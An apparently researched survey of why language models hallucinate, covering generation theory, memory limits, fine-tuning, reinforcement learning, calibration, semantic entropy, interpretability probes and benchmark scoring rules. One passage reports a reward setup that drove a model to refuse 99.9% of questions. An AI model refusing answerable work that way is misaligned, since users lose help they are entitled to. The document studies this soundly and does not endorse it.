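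An example with whole numbers in place of strings shows why. The list contains the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, and, for each whole number, the set containing it and every larger number. If the opponent has revealed every number from −5 to 40, the numbers from 41 upwards are safe because they belong to every listed set that contains the revealed numbers, but −6 may or may not be valid.

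| True set | Program produces only 41, 42, 43, … | Program also produces −6, −7, −8, … |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers from −5 upwards | Valid and complete | Some output is invalid |
| All whole numbers | Valid, but misses everything below −5 | Valid and complete |

Waiting for more evidence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone designs a program to end up covering exactly the right set, whichever it is. The opponent reveals 41, 42, 43 and so on until the program excludes −6, which it must eventually do because the set might start at −5. The opponent then reveals −6 and continues upwards until the program excludes −7. If this goes on forever, the true set is all whole numbers, and the program has wrongly excluded a number infinitely often.

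Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a general version in which the program learns from random samples. It covers every list for which Gold and Angluin's task is impossible, which includes most interesting ones. For these lists, no program of a very broad class can both avoid invalid strings and remain able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. If a program could do both, checking whether it could ever produce a given string would show whether that string is valid. That would be enough to identify the language, which is impossible for these lists.

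The proof requires that such a check be possible, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that it is possible for any program that writes one token at a time, even one that uses a code interpreter. Later papers by Charikar and Pabbaraju and by Kalavasis and colleagues dropped this requirement for a closely related class of lists. The trade-off therefore doesn't come from next-token prediction. It also doesn't mean that every next-token predictor hallucinates. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a model that only outputs "I am a language model" never does.

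The trade-off disappears if the program also receives examples of invalid strings. In the toy example, a label marking −6 as invalid settles the matter. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, because people who mark false answers supply the negative examples that pretraining lacks.

Researchers have also measured how much a valid program must leave out. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that when a language's strings have a fixed ranking, for instance by importance, a valid program can always cover at least half of the language in the long run. No program could guarantee much more, because the opponent is also using up strings and could claim about half of them even if the program knew the language from the start.

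A program can have good average coverage and still leave large gaps. For example, a program that misses the numbers from 1,024 to 1,034, 2,048 to 2,059, and a slightly longer stretch after each further power of two covers nearly 100% in the long run. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) proved that for some lists every valid program must leave arbitrarily large regions of related strings almost empty. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) showed that in the simplest case, where the strings lie along a line, the best coverage a program can guarantee in every large region is anywhere from zero to one half, depending on the list.

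These results matter less for a chatbot than they may seem to. A chatbot needs only one good answer to each question, so being unable to produce some true sentences does harm only if users need what those sentences say. The game also requires a new string at every turn, so the program can never abstain.

### Limited memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, make much more generous assumptions: the training data contain every fact and no errors, and the model may reject any claim it hasn't seen. The model still accepts some false claims because it doesn't have enough memory to store the facts exactly.

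The theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers, scattered at random among a far larger number of plausible claims. The model learns from labelled facts and non-facts, and gives each claim a confidence x between 0 and 1. The penalty is −ln x for a fact and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. Memory means the information the trained model retains about the list of facts, which may be much less than one would expect from its number of parameters.

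One might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts or become less sure of everything. Guo and Li prove that neither is the best strategy under this penalty. As facts become ever rarer among plausible claims, the best use of memory is to give every fact the same high confidence, most non-facts a confidence of zero, and the remaining non-facts exactly the same confidence as the facts. If q is the share of non-facts in this last group, then

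memory per fact, in bits = log₂(1/q)

Ten bits per fact therefore let through one non-fact in 1,024. Engineers already accept this kind of compromise when they use Bloom filters, which test whether an item is on a list without storing the whole list. A Bloom filter accepts every item on the list, but it occasionally accepts an item that isn't on it.

Suppose 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit ID numbers are real. A model that stores 20 bits per real number accepts only about one false number in a million, but that still amounts to about 9.5 million false numbers. Storing the list exactly would take about 31 bits per number. Guo and Li conclude that a model can avoid accepting anything false only if it rejects everything or has unlimited memory. Their conclusion therefore applies when the set of plausible claims grows without limit, since a fixed set needs only finite memory.

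A stricter confidence threshold doesn't help such a model, because the accepted non-facts have the same confidence as the facts. A developer could instead train the model to reject some facts, which can greatly reduce how often it accepts non-facts. With ten bits per fact, Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions gives a false acceptance rate of one in 1,024 if the model must accept every fact, but about one in four million if it may reject half of them.

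Guo and Li tested the theory by training small networks on 15,145 random 15-letter strings. The networks gave some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. By their measure, one of these networks used about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. A pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, used 14% to 22% more after fine-tuning on 10,000 ID numbers or ISBNs. These results support the mathematics, but the networks judged claims with the help of labelled non-facts. A base model writes text without such labels, so the experiments don't show how many of a chatbot's false statements are due to a lack of memory.

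### Errors that add up

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has popularised a much simpler argument. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token and can never recover, then

P(all n tokens are right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has no errors about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer only about 0.004% of the time. Under this assumption, long answers are almost certain to fail, and the cause is generating text one token at a time.

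The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a 1% risk of error at every token, whether or not the earlier tokens were right. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that has no information about an obscure person will get several details wrong in the same answer. A 1% error rate means an average of one wrong token per 100-token answer. If the errors are independent, 37% of answers are entirely right, but if they come ten at a time, 90% are. Many tokens also carry almost no risk, such as the "of" in "The capital of Australia". If only five tokens in an answer carry a 1% risk, about 95% of answers are right.

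The assumption that a model can't recover is also too strong, since a model can correct an error later in the text. If it corrects nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and 100-token answers are right about 90% of the time. At 1,000 tokens, however, the figure is back to 37%. Correcting a fixed share of errors only delays the decline, so very long answers need either better correction or an outside check.

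Extra tokens can also improve an answer, as when DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly by spelling out the word. If every extra token only added risk, spelling out the word should have made the answer less reliable.

### What abstention costs

OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". But to abstain only when uncertain, a model has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, which is much harder than abstaining on every question.

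OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer, but a model with some knowledge has to estimate how confident it should be. Guo and Li's theorem concerns the second kind of model and shows that distinguishing facts from non-facts itself requires memory. Experiments suggest that models register some of their uncertainty, though imperfectly.

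OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, give some idea of what abstention costs:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave two fewer correct answers than the older o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. Most users would accept that trade. The models also differ in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole difference. Of the 48 answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave, 26 were still wrong. If it abstained often enough to avoid those errors, it would probably also give fewer correct answers, but these figures don't show how many fewer.

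### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call hallucination inevitable may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

| Who supposedly must hallucinate | What the arguments support | What avoids the result |
|---|---|---|
| A calibrated base model | True for arbitrary facts, at a rate close to the singleton rate | Giving up calibration, mainly by abstaining |
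| Any next-token predictor | False as stated; for many languages, valid output can't also be complete | Narrower output, or negative examples |
| Any computable system | True for some truth built to defeat it, if it answers new questions | Abstaining; the errors may also be extremely rare |
| A whole product with search and checking | No general proof | Depends on the sources and the checks |

The last claim matters most to users, but the theorems address it least. Guo and Li note that retrieval removes the memory limit, because the facts no longer have to fit inside the model. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to external knowledge, but that depends on the source. A fixed collection of documents only makes the program larger, and the diagonal argument still applies to the larger program. It doesn't apply when a source can supply the right answer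 to the question at hand, because the system no longer has to compute the answer.

Checking has similar limits. An automatic checker that has learned only from valid examples can't judge −6 any better than the program it checks, but a person who knows where the set begins can tell whether −6 belongs to it. A product that summarises web pages can repeat a false page or misread a true one, and only measurement can show how often it does either.

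## Experiments on training and on models' own signals of uncertainty

The singleton theorem predicts that a base model will produce more falsehoods when more of the facts in its training data appear only once. Experiments can't refute a proven theorem, but they can show whether ordinary networks behave like the idealised ones it describes. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, made their own training data to control how often each fact appeared.

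Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. Each training statement listed six details of a real film: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. A generated statement counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the set of true statements. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. That is well below the singleton rate, but calibration got worse as the singleton rate rose, and under the theorem a poorly calibrated model can make fewer errors. They report that the exact relation varied with the model and the data, so they present only its general shape as a finding.

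They then fine-tuned four small neural networks (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, none with more than 800 million parameters) on invented biographies with seven details each. The networks again hallucinated less, and learned faster, when fewer of the biographies were singletons.

Miao and Kearns also made the networks less calibrated on purpose. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each, which made the model overconfident about those. In the smaller T5, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The error rate on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept falling without the repetition. The model might also include the repeated facts too often in what it writes.

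We can probably infer little about chatbots from the 40% figure. In both GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start of training reduced it, by 8% to 10%. GPT-2 is more like today's chatbots than T5 is, because it has a single network that continues a text from left to right, whereas T5 reads its input with a separate part. The theorem is compatible with both results. The journal lists two reviewers by their initials and institutions. They are evidently Kalai and Vempala, whose proof of the original theorem made them well qualified to judge the work but hardly neutral about it.

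### When memory overrides the prompt

One-off facts can't explain why a model contradicts information in its prompt. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* using a route-finding puzzle. They drew a network of ten points with one-way links between some of them. Each prompt listed some of the links and asked for a route from one point to another using only those. Because the links always came from the same network, a model could also memorise the whole network and ignore the list.

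Suppose the whole network has a direct link from John to Scott, but the prompt lists only links from John to Kim and from Kim to Scott. A path that follows the prompt goes through Kim, but early in training the model often wrote the direct link instead, which Dai and colleagues call path reuse. The model learned which links exist in the whole network before it learned to use only those in the prompt.

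The model eventually learned to obey the list when trained on 20% of the nearly four million possible examples. When trained on 0.1%, it never did so reliably, even though its next-token penalty kept falling on both the training examples and a separate validation set. A developer who watched only that penalty would have missed the failure.

Dai and colleagues saw a different error, which they call path compression, when the model had to find routes from memory, without a list. Later in training, it began to skip steps on routes it had seen often, so that David to John to Kim became David to Kim, a link that did not exist. All the training routes were valid, so false training data can't have caused either error.

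A chatbot that summarises an unusual contract as if it were a standard one may be showing path reuse, but a real model has far more than ten points to memorise and has seen a far greater variety of prompts.

### Teaching a model new facts

If Gao's imitation argument is right, example answers can do harm when the people who write them know things the model has never learned. Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, is a good way to test this because researchers can first check which questions the model already answers correctly.

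In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how well PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, knew them. They used short questions about people, places and works, and asked each one with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected one answer made of the most probable tokens and 16 with some randomness. They classed 36% of the facts as unknown because all 170 answers were wrong, and 24% as highly known because the non-random answer was right with every prompt. The remaining 40% fell in between.

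Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no damage if training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set was highest, after five to ten passes through the examples. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and had become worse at questions it used to get right. When every training example was an unknown fact, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

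A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer in training, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula predicts a score of 40.6% when the model has learned all of the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned both. The real model scored 43.0% and 38.8%, about two points higher at each stage, so the formula predicts the size of the drop almost exactly.

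The best training examples were facts that the model sometimes got right. A set of only these facts gave 43.6% accuracy at the early stopping point, against 40.5% for a set of highly known facts. Examples near the limit of what a model can recall seem to help it recall similar facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". Their results, converted here into shares of all test questions, were:

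| Training answer for unknown facts | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the early stopping point, this replaced about 35 wrong answers and about seven correct ones per hundred questions with abstentions. The remaining answers no longer became less accurate with further training.

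Training a model on new facts makes it less accurate on facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that this happens because the model learns a habit of answering without information. In support, they found that training on some kinds of question, such as where a place is, also reduced accuracy on other kinds, such as who founded a company.

Gekhman later helped to test a rival explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Using several models also addressed the main weakness of the earlier work, which had tested only one. In the smallest model, accuracy on highly known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts, but it did not fall when the training set contained no new facts.

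Kaplan and colleagues then trained a model on invented facts about places, giving some places lifelike names, such as "Bergadena", and others codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Lifelike names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of new facts, whereas a million facts about places with coded names caused almost none. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. If the model were picking up a habit of answering without information, the type of name shouldn't matter. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the network stores in a similar way.

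This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute Gao, because Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model got right before fine-tuning as hallucinations. Gao was writing about questions whose answers the model never had. The "I don't know" experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it removed both the new facts and the examples of answering without information.

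Kaplan and colleagues tested a remedy based on the interference explanation. They kept a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalised the new version whenever its probabilities strayed from the copy's. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to about two, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. They also fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary instructions, which contain facts only incidentally. With the standard method, accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak during training but only 2.6 points below its starting level, so the harm from everyday fine-tuning may be fairly small.

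### Rewards for solving problems

Developers train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a maths problem, and a program rewards it if the final answer is right. Usually every training problem has a solution, so the model is never rewarded for declining to answer.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) measured how reinforcement finetuning affects abstention. The researchers trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems, and every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. In one, someone has written consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erased one, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. The researchers removed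 the statement that the numbers start at 1, which made many answers possible. The model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

All four models abstained less often after reinforcement learning. One Qwen model's abstention rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The models had seldom abstained even before this training, averaging between 0% and 20%, so it removed most of an ability that was already fairly weak.

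Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. In the table, the figure before each arrow is from ordinary training, and the figure after it is from training that included the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable maths | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
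| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The smallest model needed a higher share of unanswerable problems than the others, and began to abstain often only at 30%. At 50%, the drawbacks became serious, with the Llama model's average accuracy on solvable problems falling from 36% to 25%.

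Song and colleagues see the factual results as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The experiment can't establish that, because every answerable test in it was a maths test. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question, including what the capital of France is, would score 100% in the third column. Two of the researchers also checked 300 of the altered problems in the training data and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

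The evidence for the loss of abstention itself is stronger. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a much larger comparison by researchers at Meta, covered 20 models and 20 sets of questions and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average.

Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it refuse far too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes experiments on models that search for information before they answer. A model that started reinforcement learning from scratch, with a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing, ended up refusing 99.9% of the time. A likely reason is that an untrained model rarely finds the right answer, so even a tiny reward for refusing earns it more than trying to answer. Fine-tuning on examples of refusal had the opposite effect, with too few refusals, at 10% to 13%.

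A more specific reward may work better. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for answering correctly. When a question was unanswerable, they rewarded it for both abstaining and identifying the missing information, so it couldn't earn the full reward by refusing every question. They report that the model handled unanswerable questions about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-R1 and still did well on answerable ones.

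### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them, and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. For the base model, the probabilities matched these frequencies almost exactly, with an average gap of 0.007. After post-training, the gap was 0.074.

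The charts cover one model and one format, and OpenAI published few details of the training in between. The charts also don't show whether post-training left the model's confidence unable to separate good answers from bad ones or only made that confidence too extreme.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had already found signs of the milder problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their models also looked badly calibrated after training on human preferences, but changing a single setting largely corrected this. They raised the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its top choice, to 2.5. This flattened all the probabilities. With two options, 90% and 10% become about 71% and 29%. The order of the options stays the same, so the useful information must still have been there.

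In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested calibration with open questions instead of multiple choice. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, although they hadn't been trained to be. Reinforcement learning during post-training systematically broke the calibration, and so did having the model write out its reasoning before answering. OpenAI's finding therefore seems to hold for models other than GPT-4 and for open questions.

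Companies seldom release the base versions of the leading commercial models, so outsiders usually can't repeat such comparisons on them, but they can still check whether the finished models are overconfident. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four of these models factual questions and stated in each prompt that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer. A model should then answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. All four gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. This shows that the finished models were overconfident, but not which stage of training made them so.

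### Asking a model to check its own answers

If post-training mostly distorts a model's signal of uncertainty rather than removing it, researchers should be able to read that signal in some other way. Kadavath and colleagues tried two methods, with models of up to 52 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, the model answers a question, then is shown its answer and asked whether it is true or false. The probability it gives to "true" is the answer's score, called P(True). In the larger models, high scores matched correct answers reasonably well, and the scores became more reliable when the model could compare several of its own attempts before judging one.

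In the second method, Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how often it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were right as the target. They call the prediction P(IK), for "I know". It rose, as it should, when the prompt included a document containing the answer. On new kinds of questions, it still partly separated easy questions from hard ones, but the percentages were no longer reliable.

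Neither method gives a model direct access to the truth. P(True) comes from the same network as the answer, so if the training text repeats a myth, the model may well write the myth and then rate it as true. Gekhman and colleagues also compared P(True) with their own method of asking each question 170 times. The model could correctly answer questions about the facts that P(True) marked as unknown more often than questions about the facts that repeated questioning marked as unknown. They call the comparison preliminary, and their method takes far more computation.

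### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also relies on asking a question repeatedly. It measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford made it widely known with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), published in *Nature*. Suppose someone asks a model five times where an architect was born and it answers: "Lyon", "He was born in Lyon", "Lyon, France", "Marseille" and "Nice".

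1. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. The first three form one group, and the other two stand alone.
2. Work out each group's share of the answers, here 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
3. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is a group's share. This gives 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32, or about 0.95.

If all five answers had meant Lyon, the entropy would be 0, and if they had named five different cities, it would be ln 5, or about 1.61. Comparing the answers as strings would also give 1.61, because no two are identical, even though three of them agree. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The simpler version shown here also works on commercial chatbots whose probabilities aren't available.

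Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored each detector by how often it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, a clear improvement on ordinary entropy (about 0.69) and P(True) (0.70), but it still ranked about one pair in five incorrectly.

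Some of the errors come from the grouping step. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the usual procedure depends on the order of the answers and forces each one into exactly one group. In the example, a strict judge might not accept that "Lyon" implies "Lyon, France", since other places are called Lyon. The third answer would then form its own group, and the entropy would rise from 0.95 to 1.33 although the answers had not changed. Li and Du propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

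Better grouping can't help when every sample is wrong in the same way. If a model answers "Sydney" five times when asked for the capital of Australia, the entropy is 0, as it would be for five correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and not errors that a model has learned from its training text.

A simple check by Kalai and colleagues on the four commercial models gives some idea of how common stable errors are. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

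| Model | Correct, without check | Wrong, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but only a third from Claude. Claude already declined about a third of the questions without the check, so perhaps most of its remaining errors were ones it repeated. Some errors may also have survived because the model misjudged two different answers as consistent, and a third or fourth attempt would have exposed others. Even so, wrong answers that a model gives twice are clearly not rare.

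### Detectors inside the network

Sampling many answers is slow, so other researchers look for signs of error in the model's internal activity. They record the activity while the model writes, label each answer as right or wrong, and train a small program, called a probe, to predict the label from the activity.

Hadas Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), found that probes detect errors best at the words that contain the answer, such as the name of a city. Probes trained on one set of questions generally transferred poorly to others, which suggests that there is no single internal signal for truth. The researchers also found cases where a probe could pick out the right answer from the model's samples even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

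Oscar Obeso and colleagues were more successful in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers, using labels from checking each item on the web. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the probes scored 0.90 on the same scale as before, while semantic entropy scored 0.71. The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, although their training data included no maths. Probes may transfer better when their training examples are varied, but two studies with different models and tasks aren't enough to establish that.

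A probe shows only that some internal activity accompanies errors. The probe might be responding to how rare a name is, for example, in which case it would help detect errors about obscure people but not myths about famous ones. Researchers have to change the activity to find out whether it affects the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic broke the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a famous name. One group of features leads the model to decline to answer, and it is active by default when someone asks a question. When the question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress this group and the model answers. Nothing suppresses it when the question contains an invented name, Michael Batkin, so the model declines. When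 the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin played chess.

This arrangement can fail if the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who is well known in AI, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model had no suitable title to give.

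Javier Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025). By changing the features for familiar and unfamiliar names, they could make a chat model refuse to answer questions about well-known people and films or invent details about unknown ones. They had found these features in the base model, so post-training seems to have linked refusal to a signal that pretraining had already created.

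Anthropic's account of the circuit rests on a small number of prompts to one model. Lindsey and colleagues traced connections in a simplified copy of the network, which doesn't always behave like the original. They say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody has yet shown what share of a chatbot's everyday false answers is triggered by a familiar name.

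## How scoring rules reward or penalise guessing

Chatbots often answer questions wrongly even when their own signals of uncertainty could have been used to flag the error. Kalai and colleagues partly attribute this to tests that give no credit for abstaining. Such tests favour guessing because a guess has some chance of earning credit. Their further claim, that this incentive helps explain why hallucination persists, is much harder to establish because it depends on what developers do.

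### Five ways to score the same answers

Suppose a model is asked N questions, answers C correctly and W wrongly, and abstains on the other A. The table shows five common measures calculated from OpenAI's SimpleQA results for the older o4-mini, which abstained on 1% of the questions, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52%.

| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
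| Accuracy | C/N | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | W/N | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong answers, share of attempted questions | W/(C + W) | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly | W/(W + A) | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | (C − W)/N | −51% | −4% |

o4-mini is ahead only on accuracy. The net score subtracts one point for each error, so a program that always abstained would score zero, higher than either model.

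Reports may call any of the three error rates "the hallucination rate", and each can mislead. A model that always abstains has a perfect W/N of 0%. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest has a perfect W/(C + W), also 0%. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong, without abstaining, has a W/(W + A) of 100%, the same as a model that gets everything wrong.

Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison and got somewhat different figures. The newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The two models ranked in the same order as before on all five measures.

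When both models were then told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy had come from declining questions, not from knowing less. Per hundred questions, it gave about six more correct answers and about 56 more wrong ones. Fewer than one in ten of the extra attempts succeeded, which suggests that the model had mostly been right to abstain.

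### The guessing threshold

Let a correct answer earn one point, an abstention zero, and a wrong answer −L. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering with a 60% chance | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions |
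|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −651 | −212 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold is zero, so any guess that has a chance of being right is worth making. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gives two more correct answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong ones, so a penalty of just over 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

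A tester can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. The threshold is therefore 75% under both rules. (The September 2025 preprint from OpenAI gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of scoring wrong answers below blanks to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on recognition programs, which studied the trade-off between making errors and refusing to classify an item. OpenAI lists exams that have used this kind of scoring, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. If a correct answer earns one point and a blank earns zero, a quarter-point penalty on a five-option question makes a blind guess worth nothing on average,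 because answering breaks even at a 0.25/1.25, or 20%, chance of being right.

Students usually know about the penalty for wrong answers before they start, but testers of language models have mostly applied it afterwards, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) had already used prompts that stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. The newer part of the proposal is to add such rules to the tests that developers already compete on, instead of writing more tests of hallucination.

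Stating the rule also avoids an argument about what the penalty should be. No single value of L suits every question, because a wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an overstated weight limit for a lift could kill someone. If the test states L, every model has the same task, even if the value is arbitrary.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common accuracy-only scoring is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests, and three tests appear on both. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), are single benchmarks.

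| Benchmarks | How they grade an answer | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Agreement with a reference answer | None |
| HLE | Multiple choice or agreement with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Automatic checks that a text follows instructions | None |
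| SWE-bench | Software tests, passed or failed | None |
| WildBench | Model judge, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Perhaps a little |

Even WildBench, the only exception, may favour guessing. Under its instructions, a response that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a judge might well see "I don't know" that way. A fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

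Several of the other tests also use model judges, which sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct. HLE reports a separate calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

The survey supports the claim that the best-known tests give no credit for abstaining, though some create a stronger incentive to invent facts than others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that random guessing always beats abstaining on multiple-choice questions, whereas on open questions a guess helps only if the model has some information to go on. IFEval is hardly relevant to the argument, because it consists of tasks like writing a long summary without commas, to which "I don't know" would rarely be a sensible reply.

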